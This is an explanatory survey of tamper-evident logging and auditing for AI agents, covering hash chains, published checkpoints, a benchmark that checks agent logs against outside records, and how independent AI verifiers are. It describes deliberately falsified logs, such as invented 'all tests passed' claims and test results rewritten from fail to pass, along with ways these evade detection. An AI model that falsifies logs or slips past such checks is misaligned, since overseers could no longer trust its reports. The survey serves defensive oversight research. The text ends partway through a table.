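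The operator can also use a tree to prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the customer has the checkpoint h1234 from when the log had four entries. The operator supplies h5, and the customer combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If they match, that one extra hash is enough to show that the first four entries are unchanged. Crosby and Wallach needed such proofs because, unlike the 1999 work, they assumed that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start. Their design relies on outside auditors who keep asking for proofs. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will check a particular checkpoint, it can tamper unnoticed with the entries that the checkpoint covers.

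A failure in a public certificate log shows how sensitive the method is. In June 2021, a monitoring program computed the root of the first 65,569,149 certificates in a log called Yeti 2022, and the result did not match the log's published checkpoint. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where a single bit of a hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explained that repairing the log would have meant finding data to match the wrong hash, which is infeasible. The operator could not fix the log, so browsers had to stop relying on it.

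Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures of Certificate Transparency logs from 2016 to 2025 and attributes only one to a security compromise. Most came from the way the software stored or merged entries. One operator accidentally published conflicting checkpoints by reusing a log's key for a test log. A mismatch in an agent's log therefore proves that something is wrong with the log, but an auditor needs other evidence to call it fraud.

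### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a chain, trees and published checkpoints in a prototype for AI agents and tested what each layer adds. The recorder intercepts every tool call and adds an entry that contains the hash of the previous entry. After every 100 entries, it closes the batch and builds a tree over it. It then hashes the batch's root, *M*ₜ, together with the previous batch's result:

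*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

The sign ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The recorder publishes the 32-byte value *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Each result depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break. If the agent acts once a second and there is a checkpoint every 100 entries, someone could rewrite about 100 seconds of recent history unnoticed.

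For the tampering tests, the team generated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and the last two in the log.

| Attack | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present two conflicting histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

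There were no false alarms. The chain's detection rate was 90% because it caught changes at nine of the ten positions and missed the change to the final entry. In this design, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it but not its own, so a change to the last entry goes undetected. If the team had picked positions at random, the chain would have missed about one attack in 10,000. But the last entry deserves special attention because it records what the agent did just before the log stopped.

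The tree closed this gap because the test log ended exactly at the end of a batch, so the tree already covered the final entry. If a log stopped at event 9,950, the last 50 entries would have no tree until the recorder closed the batch early.

The first three rows also describe a careless forger, who changes an entry but doesn't recompute the later hashes. In the bottom row, the forger recomputes them, creating a second, internally valid history, as in the five-payment example. To test this case, the team recorded one history with checkpoints and a rival version through a separate recorder, then compared the rival with the published roots. Without those roots, both versions passed every check. This row should matter most to a customer who distrusts the operator.

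The perfect scores follow almost directly from how hashes work, so the tests mainly confirm that the code does what the design intends. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic workloads. They used their only real data, 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, to measure delay and not to test tampering. They also did not test any system that publishes checkpoints without a blockchain, so their results show that publishing checkpoints matters, but not whether a blockchain is a better place for them than any other.

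### Where to lodge a checkpoint

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log. It shows the bank a history with the $980 payment and the customer one with a $98 payment, and signs a valid checkpoint for each. They can detect the fraud only by comparing checkpoints or by getting them from a source that shows everyone the same ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare candidates for this source analytically.

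| Where the checkpoint goes | Whom the user has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Does it survive if the operator fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with the operator's key and handed over | Whoever controls the key | The key | Yes, if the operator delivered it |
| Transparency log (a public, append-only list) | The log's operator | Which log to use | Yes, if others keep copies |
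| Timestamping service | The service | Which service to use | Yes, if others keep copies |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse its entries | Nothing about where checkpoints go | Yes, but only the checkpoint |

A timestamp proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain time, which exposes a history that somebody invented later. It is less useful against someone who keeps two conflicting logs from the start, because a service that stamps any hash it receives will stamp both. Transparency logs have a related weakness. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different readers, and that users therefore have to treat it as a trusted third party.

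The usual way to stop a log from showing different histories to different users is to have witnesses sign its checkpoints. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes their use in a small public directory of encryption keys. Before signing a checkpoint, each witness requires proof that it extends the last one the witness received from that log, which is the only one the witness needs to store. Users of the directory accept a checkpoint once two of three witnesses have signed it. Any two pairs from a group of three share at least one member (2 + 2 − 3 = 1), so the directory can show two histories only if some witness signs both.

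The directory's operator must not control the shared member. In Valsorda's example, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the organisation that also runs the directory. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign both histories, while each of the two outside witnesses honestly signed the only one it had seen. A user who suspects the operator should require both outside signatures. A count of witness devices can also overstate how independent they are. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* lists 15 devices held by different custodians, but acknowledges that they all depend on one team's reputation.

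The main attraction of a blockchain is that the parties need not choose a keeper in advance. That helps when two firms whose agents have dealt with each other end up in a dispute they had not planned for. The user still has to learn which blockchain account belongs to the operator, normally from the operator itself, and somebody has to notice if the operator delays its checkpoints. The blockchain contains only hashes, so if the operator loses the log and nobody has a copy, the checkpoint proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

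Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for a firm's internal audits. They think a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when the firm and its auditor have already agreed on who will keep the log. A customer who can name a witness in the contract also has little need for a blockchain.

### Showing some entries and hiding others

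An auditor investigating three payments out of a thousand doesn't need to read the other 997. In the Flight Recorder, the chain and trees cover short records that contain a hash of each event's full content. The recorder encrypts the content and stores it separately. It derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a separate key for each event from the batch key.

The operator gives the auditor the three event keys. The auditor decrypts the contents of each event, checks them against the hash in its record, and follows the tree to the published root. Each event key opens only its own event, but a batch key opens the whole batch, so a court order for that key would expose every event in it. Tool names and times stay readable throughout.

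The operator also controls disclosure under this arrangement. It can refuse to hand over a key, but it can't deny that the entry exists. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the trusted machine instead decides what each reader may see. Each entry's key depends on the entry's type, so a reader who requests a forbidden entry under a false type receives a key that doesn't work.

Separating content from hashes also helps when somebody has to erase personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, clears the encrypted content of old entries without breaking the hash chain. An auditor can still confirm whether the system allowed or refused a call, but can no longer read the erased details.

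Other designs keep only hashes of sensitive details, as Sharif's draft requires. An attacker can still recover short or predictable content by hashing likely values and looking for matches, so the draft's claim that nobody can reverse the hash of an entry's content is too strong. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for this reason. Payments are just as easy to guess, since someone who knew every other detail of one could hash all the whole-dollar amounts up to $10,000 in a moment.

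### Missing entries and captured recorders

As Zhao proved, none of these layers can reveal an action that was never logged, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. In the documentation of *halo-record*, a witness is said to prove completeness, but only in the looser sense that it can show no entry disappeared after a checkpoint. Specialised hardware could make the recorder harder for an agent to bypass, but the Flight Recorder's team has left that to future work.

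The other limit is that an intruder who controls the recording machine can make it write anything from then on, and the new entries will have correct hashes and valid signatures. Schneier and Kelsey thought no security measure could prevent this. A designer can still choose how often the recorder reports to a safe machine, and they advised basing that interval on how often one expects a break-in.

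If an agent's own tool call gives the intruder control, a recorder that waits for the call to finish may never record it accurately. Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to log any action that changes something outside the agent before they carry it out. To be safe from the intruder, that entry, or a checkpoint covering it, also has to leave the machine before the call runs. With a fast and reliable connection, the recorder can send off each entry as it writes it. Schneier and Kelsey mention a cruder version from the 1980s, in which the astronomer Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the log.

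## Comparing the agent's log with a record kept outside it

An auditor who suspects a harness left something out of its log, or made something up, needs a second account of the same run. Dai and colleagues tested how much a second account helps and how much an auditor can detect without one. Their benchmark, *Hearsay*, is named after a term from the rules of evidence in court, which they use for any log that no source other than its writer confirms.

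In their tests, five harnesses for coding agents (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) each worked on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, such as a "dry run" option that writes data anyway. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each harness ran each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 primary runs. The team then repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 runs using three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

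Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and a panel of volunteers then read the logs. With each log, the AI readers also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. They had to say what steps the agent took, what the fault was, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the log. They also had to quote the passages that supported each answer.

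A mechanical rule then labelled every quoted passage by who wrote it. A passage counts as *corroborated* if the agent did not write it. In one log, for example, a tool's output lists a test file as unchanged, and the agent then writes that all checks pass. Only the tool's output counts as corroborated. This standard is lenient because the harness copied the tool's output into the log and could have changed it. A passage counts as *witnessed* only if it comes from outside the harness.

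### What readers can tell from the log alone

Most auditors would have only the agent's log. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Thirteen had nothing like one, and the other three had an append-only log that the same software writes, in one case with a checksum. An AI model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. No person rechecked this finding, and the survey excluded closed-source products such as Claude Code.

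A hash chain does not show whether the agent's log was accurate when written. The team made aider write a false log in 28 runs, and aider's own hash chain verified in all of them. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed.

The readers did much better at understanding what had gone wrong than at checking the log.

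| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence corroborated, by the reader's own labels | Evidence corroborated, by the rule | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

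The log was clearly useful, since the AI readers could name the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But they overrated their evidence by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points respectively. Only 16% to 22% of their citations came from outside the harness, and 4% to 15% quoted text that did not appear in the material. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the team predicted that Claude's gap would be at least 10 points on those runs too, and it was 30. Human annotators agreed with the rule on only 82 of 100 citations, but when they disagreed with it about who wrote a passage, they were usually stricter, which would make the gaps wider.

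For the last two columns, the team copied 115 logs and altered each copy by removing an entry, rewording one (for example, to report a failed test as passed) or adding an invented one. They refined the alterations until Claude, given both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. DeepSeek picked correctly in 70 of the 115 pairs, slightly better than chance, so the alterations were still somewhat detectable.

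Gemini flagged far more of the altered logs than Claude did, but also far more of the unaltered ones. For both models, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by about 44 points. For the smallest changes, Gemini flagged 97% of the altered logs and 83% of the unaltered ones, so a flag from Gemini was weak evidence of alteration. The human panel raised few false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the alterations.

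Omissions were especially hard to spot, and neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell a log with a missing reply from an honest one. The team asked both models directly whether the falsified aider logs, and 14 honest ones, were faithful accounts. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs (its answer on the other honest log was unusable). DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest logs.

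Claude flagged the invented sentence about passing tests in all 14 logs, none of which contained test output to support it. But when asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's report every time. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14, but it also flagged 11 of 14 honest logs, so this is little evidence that it can detect inventions. A stronger model might catch more of them, but by Zhao's argument about identical records, no reader can detect an omission that leaves the log looking exactly like an honest one.

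### Two places to record, two directions to compare

Dai and colleagues use an outside record, which they call a *ledger*, with two parts. A relay program between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. The sandbox records which processes start in the environment, how they end and which files change. The harness cannot write to the ledger. A hash chain links the ledger's entries, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another small program copies the harness's log as it grows, which exposes any later edit to that log.

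A comparison program then divides the log into units. A unit is one piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output. The program searches the other record for a match for each unit.

Suppose the invoice agent ends its run with "I couldn't send the invoice," but the harness logs "I've emailed the invoice." Going from the outside record to the log, the program finds a reply that the log lacks. Going from the log to the outside record, it finds a reply that the model never gave. Each kind of falsehood leaves its own pattern:

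| What the harness did | Outside record checked against log | Log checked against outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a reply | The reply has no match | No discrepancy |
| Invented a reply | No discrepancy | The reply has no match |
| Changed a reply | The original has no match | The new version has no match |

An auditor who compared in only one direction would therefore miss either omissions or inventions. The matching needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format, because every harness stores its log differently, and a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. Each exemption depends on the text's position in the log, not its content. The matching needs no AI model and no judgement about whether an entry sounds plausible.

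The AI readers gained little from the outside record. On the primary runs, having it changed how often they named the fault by two points or less. The team did not test whether readers could use the record to find alterations, so the results below cover only the mechanical comparison.

### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison caught every falsification in the 28 aider logs, but that test was easy because the team knew what to expect. A better test used 115 altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, which the team had set aside while developing the rules for most formats. The program read one log at a time without the unaltered copy, as an auditor would. It found 109 of the 115 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewordings and 38 of 43 inventions.

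The false-alarm rate on these logs is open to dispute because it depends on which exemptions one accepts. With only the exemptions that the team had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs (32%). Most of these alarms had one harmless cause. A harness logs the last tool output of a run but does not need to send it back to the model, so the copy of the model's traffic lacks it. The team had foreseen this for one log format and, after reading the logs, extended the exemption to two more, which left 4 false alarms (3%). A further change to the rule for aider left 1 (1%). These changes are reasonable, but the logs helped to shape the exemptions, so they can't also provide an unbiased false-alarm rate.

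The GPT-5.5 runs avoid this problem because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. In these runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. This is the strongest result in the study, though 84 logs cannot show that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate were 3.5%, 84 clean logs would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

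A program that never flagged anything would also have no false alarms. To rule that out, the team compared 199 clean logs with the outside record of a different task, and the program flagged all 199.

They later ran the other two harnesses, cline and opencode, under the same fixed rules. The findings on 56 clean logs again included no invented entries, and the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those 52 count only because the team, after seeing the result, corrected how the scoring program read opencode's database. Cline shortens long files in its log, so 6 of its 28 clean logs differed from what the model had received. These differences are real but harmless, and an auditor would have to spend time separating them from the rest.

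The team also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add 100 inventions that the comparison would miss, in two rounds of 50. The original rules caught 65 of the 100. After the first round, the team changed one line of the rules, and the new version caught all 50 inventions in the second round. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 clean cline logs, where the original rules had raised none.

### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

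The team also used this comparison to discover SWE-agent's unlogged refusals, a fault that nobody had planted. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made through SWE-agent (9%) were missing from the log. The missing calls affected 19 of the 28 runs.

Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with more than one call. Another 14 included a setting, `timeout`, that SWE-agent does not accept. The remaining two are unexplained. When SWE-agent rejected a reply, it sent the model the reason, and the log kept only the model's later, acceptable reply.

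SWE-agent refused these calls, so the actions the log doesn't show were attempted but never carried out. The attempts could still matter. If a model issued a call to delete a customer's files alongside two harmless calls, an investigator would want to know about it even though the files were untouched.

At its fixed settings, the comparison flagged 15 of the 19 affected logs. These flags do not count as false alarms, because the entries are missing. Of the 365 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader in some way, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a log alone whether it was one of the 33.

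### When the harness misleads the model too

A copy of the model's traffic proves only what the harness and the model sent each other. If the harness sends the model a false test result and writes the same result in its log, the log will match the copy.

The team built this case with mini-swe-agent. They added code that changed the result to a pass whenever the task's main test failed, before the model or the log received it. The model's side of the outside record also contained the false result, because the harness had sent it.

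The environment side exposed the lie because it did not rely on the harness's account of the test. The sandbox recorded the test's own *exit code*, the number a program returns when it ends, which is zero for success and non-zero for failure. If the log reports a pass but the exit code is non-zero, one of the two is wrong. This check caught the lie in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to replace, and it raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

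Two of the falsified runs ended with the fault still in place. Claude correctly reported both faults as unfixed when it had only the log, but reported both as fixed when it also had the outside record, apparently because the model's side of that record repeated the false result. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that more evidence can mislead a reader who does not notice that two entries have the same source.

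An exit code is also much less informative than the full output. It can show that a test failed, but not which part failed or what the program printed.

### Who keeps the outside record

The design assumes an honest operator. The operator runs the sandbox and controls the database that holds the outside record, so it could rewrite both the agent's log and the outside record to match. The harness is easier to contain. In the GPT-5.5 runs, it could reach the network only through the relay program, and no other outside connection succeeded.

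The company that hosts the model may keep its own copy of each call, which can serve as another check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the outside record byte for byte, and comparing the copies with the logs gave the same findings. In the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, though all of those matched too.

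The provider's copy is not a full replacement. It covers only the model's side, so it would also have contained the false test result. And if the company that runs the agent also hosts the model, the copy is not independent of the operator.

The necessary content of the outside record took up 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. The team's version took up 2.78 times as much, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program kept each rewrite. The relay added about a thousandth of a second to a model call.

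All these figures come from coding tasks of seven minutes or less, run by one team on its own machines. To check an agent that works through remote services, an auditor would also need records from those services, and the study did not test whether the comparison stays as accurate when the auditor has to combine them.

### Other ways to get a second account

Outside recorders can also check what an agent writes about itself. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a system in which the agent records each step and its reasons, while three programs separately record its calls to tool servers, its shell commands and its changes to files. After the run, another program matches the two sets of records and computes a score from 0 to 1. In their example, an agent reports that it searched the Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn. The comparison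 can expose this error, but it cannot confirm the agent's stated reasons. Vispute and Kadam do not report how many false entries their system catches. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, is also intended to capture what crossed the network and not only what a framework logs.

The underlying idea is much older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. They had no single outside recorder. Instead, each computer obtains signed evidence from the others:

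1. The sender logs a message and attaches a signed hash of its log, which commits it to having sent the message.
2. The receiver checks the signature, logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each of them passes the other's signed hashes to that computer's *witnesses*, a group of computers assigned to check it.
4. The witnesses request the log and compare it with the hashes. A missing entry or a second version of the log will not match.
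5. The witnesses feed the recorded inputs into a correct copy of the software. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, the computer broke the rules.

The signed hashes expose faults that no single partner could see. In one example, a server with ten units of storage grants eight units to one client and five to another. Each grant looks valid to the client that receives it, but together they exceed the server's storage. The server might try to hide this by keeping a separate log for each client, but the witnesses would find that the hashes do not fit a single log.

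The replay in step 5 goes further than the *Hearsay* comparison because it tests whether the computer behaved correctly, not just whether its log is true. But replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually don't. An auditor might still be able to replay the harness, using the model's recorded replies as inputs, but no reference copy of the model defines a single correct reply to compare those with.

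PeerReview also cannot verify what a computer reports about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The false test result is the same problem, and detecting either one requires another source of information about the event. If a computer does not answer, the others can suspect it but cannot prove a fault. A computer's faults may also go undetected unless the computer or at least one of its witnesses is honest.

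The system needs every party to sign and keep records, so it suits agents that deal with each other regularly better than an agent that calls an ordinary website. The signed receipts that Figuera proposes for AI agents have the same limitation. A ledger at the harness's boundaries needs no cooperation from the services an agent calls, but it leaves the operator in control of the record.

### When there is no outside record

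Sometimes only the text that the agents produced survives. Someone may have copied it into an email or a report without the log or the names of the agents that wrote it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) summarises recovery experiments for this situation, and *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full method.

The method leaves a faint signal in the text by biasing each agent's choice of words with a secret key. The key assigns a number to each word (strictly, each *token*, which may be part of a word) that could come next, and the assignment changes with the words just before it. The software makes words with high numbers slightly more likely. Later, an auditor who has all the keys looks up the number *x*ⱼ(*a*) of each word *j* under the key of each agent *a*, and averages the numbers over a window of *w* words starting at position *t*:

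*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*)

Suppose one agent drafts reports and another reviews them. Four words score 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 under the drafting agent's key, an average of 0.7. Under the reviewing agent's key, the same words score −0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, an average of 0.05. The auditor would attribute the passage to the drafting agent. The auditor then moves the window along the text, and a lasting change in the scores marks the point where another agent took over.

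The method was 82% to 87% accurate, while two ordinary AI models dividing the same text without the signal reached 32% at best. The method also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, but not which agents had communicated behind the scenes.

Identifying which agent wrote a passage is much easier than identifying which agent caused a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this on transcripts of failed runs in which people had already identified the responsible agent. Given complete transcripts that carried the signal, AI readers named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how they worked through the text. When the agents' names were removed, they named the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases with the signal, compared with 0% to 4% without it.

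The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because each agent must add the signal as it writes and someone must keep the keys. Heavy rewriting of the text gradually destroys the signal. The method cannot establish whether an action complied with a policy or repair an altered log.

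## How independent a verifier is of the agent it checks

In the mini-swe-agent test, the log and the copy of the model's traffic showed the same false result because the same harness had supplied both. Similarly, if a firm checks its agent with a second copy of the same AI model, whatever misled the first copy may well mislead the second, so that both agree on a false result.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls and pays the verifier (*P*), which components it shares with the agent (*S*), and who could have altered its evidence (*E*). They argue that accountants' usual yes-or-no test of independence, based on money and relationships, is too coarse for AI agents.

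| Grade | Control and payment (*P*) | Shared components (*S*) | Evidence (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different version of the model; shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the agent cannot change but the operator or provider can |
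| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with checkpoints that an outsider holds |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | As for 2, plus attestation (a processor's signed statement of which program it is running) |

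The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, *g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*). An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for control, but the overall grade is 0 if that auditor uses the agent's model to read the agent's own account of its work. If a vendor won't disclose its components, the audit gets at most 1 for *S*. The evidence grade is the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. The audit of the March emails would get 1, because the agent could not rewrite the gateway's log but the firm's IT department could.

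The evidence scale covers the integrity of records but not their completeness. Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn found this when applying the grades to the company's own records of 3,413 public web addresses. At 82 of those addresses, the software might have read only part of the content, usually because it stopped at a fixed limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

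### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Most outside audits of algorithms would get 2 for control, because the audited firm hires and pays the auditor. Such an auditor may hesitate to report a fault for fear of losing the client. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, each grade of control has a probability that the auditor reports a fault it has found: 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for a hired firm and 1 for a body that a third party appoints. They chose these probabilities rather than measuring them.

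Existing rules cover control much more than the other two scales. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's ties to the firm. A British government toolkit from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they should be. The EU's AI Act allows some providers of high-risk systems to assess their own systems and requires others to use a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to do these assessments. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3, which looks generous because the Act lets providers choose which body to use.

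Public auditing has a more detailed scale. PEFA, a framework for assessing how governments manage public money, gives its top mark to a national audit office only if the office is independent of the government in several respects, including how its head is appointed and removed, which audits it plans, how it publicises its reports, and how it gets and spends its budget. The law must also guarantee this independence, and the office must have unrestricted access to records. Ghanem and Al-Bander's top grade covers appointment, payment and access, but not who can dismiss the auditor or block a report. This omission has little practical effect so far because auditors of AI agents with a grade of 3 barely exist, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge.

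### How shared errors weaken a second opinion

Suppose an agent overlooks 10% of the faults in its own work, and a verifier also misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of faults (0.10 × 0.10). If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10% and the verifier adds nothing. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *ρ* between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. When both have the same miss rate *p*,

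Pr(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If an agent and its verifier each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, then about 5% of all faults are missed by both. The verifier therefore catches only about half of the faults the agent missed, whereas an independent verifier with the same miss rate would catch 90% of them.

A similar calculation shows how much a panel of verifiers is worth. Suppose there are *n* verifiers, the errors of each have variance *σ*², and the errors of every pair have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

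(*σ*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

For *m* independent verifiers, it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the **effective number** of verifiers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If nine verifiers are worth only two independent ones, then 1 + 8*ρ* = 9/2, so the correlation *ρ* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or about 2.3 independent verifiers.

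In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent judges. On another test, where the models chose the better of two answers, the figures were 0.44 and 1.99.

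On the sentence test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors. People disagree about many of these sentences, which could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

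### Blind spots and hard cases

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain correlation by shared components. A **common-cause miss** is a fault that the agent and its verifier both overlook for the same reason, such as a hidden instruction that fools every model in a family. If each shared component *c* causes such a miss with probability *γ*_c, then the chance that at least one does is

*γ* = 1 − (1 − *γ*₁)(1 − *γ*₂)(1 − *γ*₃)…

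Otherwise, each reviewer independently misses the fault with probability *q*, which gives an overall miss rate of *p* = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*. For *k* reviewers, counting the agent as the first,

Pr(all miss) = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ

As the panel grows, *q*ᵏ shrinks towards zero but *γ* stays the same, so adding similar verifiers cannot bring the panel's miss rate below *γ*. If each verifier has a miss rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.4375, *γ* is 4.6%, which means common causes account for 46% of each verifier's misses. Reliability engineers call this share the *beta factor*, and the safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.5% to 5% for electronic equipment of diverse design.

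The same correlation could arise without a floor. Taiko Toeda of the Tokyo company MOBIUS reran the study from its published code and wrote a comment on it, *Declared Parameters, Ordinal Grades* (October 2026). Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Toeda with pointing out that 4.6% is only the highest floor that fits the data. Faults may instead vary in difficulty, so that some are hard for everyone but none is certain to fool everyone. Both explanations fit the same results for one and two reviewers, and they separate only from the third:

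| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with common causes | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Kohli's published counts allow a rough test of the two models with nine judges, whose average error rate was 32.5%. The common-cause model, fitted to that rate and the measured correlation, predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of the sentence pairs and all right on about 12%. The varying-difficulty model predicts about 5% and 29%, close to the actual figures of 5.1% and 29%. On this task, then, the judges' shared errors seem to come much more from hard questions than from a fixed blind spot. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone adding verifiers to catch ordinary mistakes, but less so for anyone defending against an attacker, who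 can search for an instruction that fools a whole model family.

A much older experiment also shows that errors can coincide without shared components. In safety-critical software, engineers sometimes commission several versions of a program from separate programmers and combine their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. The experiment ran 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification, through a million tests each. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than chance would predict. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

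The experiment covered a single programming problem, and Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it tested only whether failures were statistically independent and did not show that extra versions are useless. The result still matters for *S*, because a verifier with a grade of 3 has nothing in common with the agent that anyone could list, yet both may still find the same faults hard. This applies to people too. Even an expensive test programme can't rule out this shared difficulty for very reliable systems, because, as Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues, no experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions cheap to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version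 programming* (2026) observes.

### Newer measurements of AI judges

Kohli's judges included older models such as GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer errors, but they may share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and measured a correlation of 0.36.

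| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
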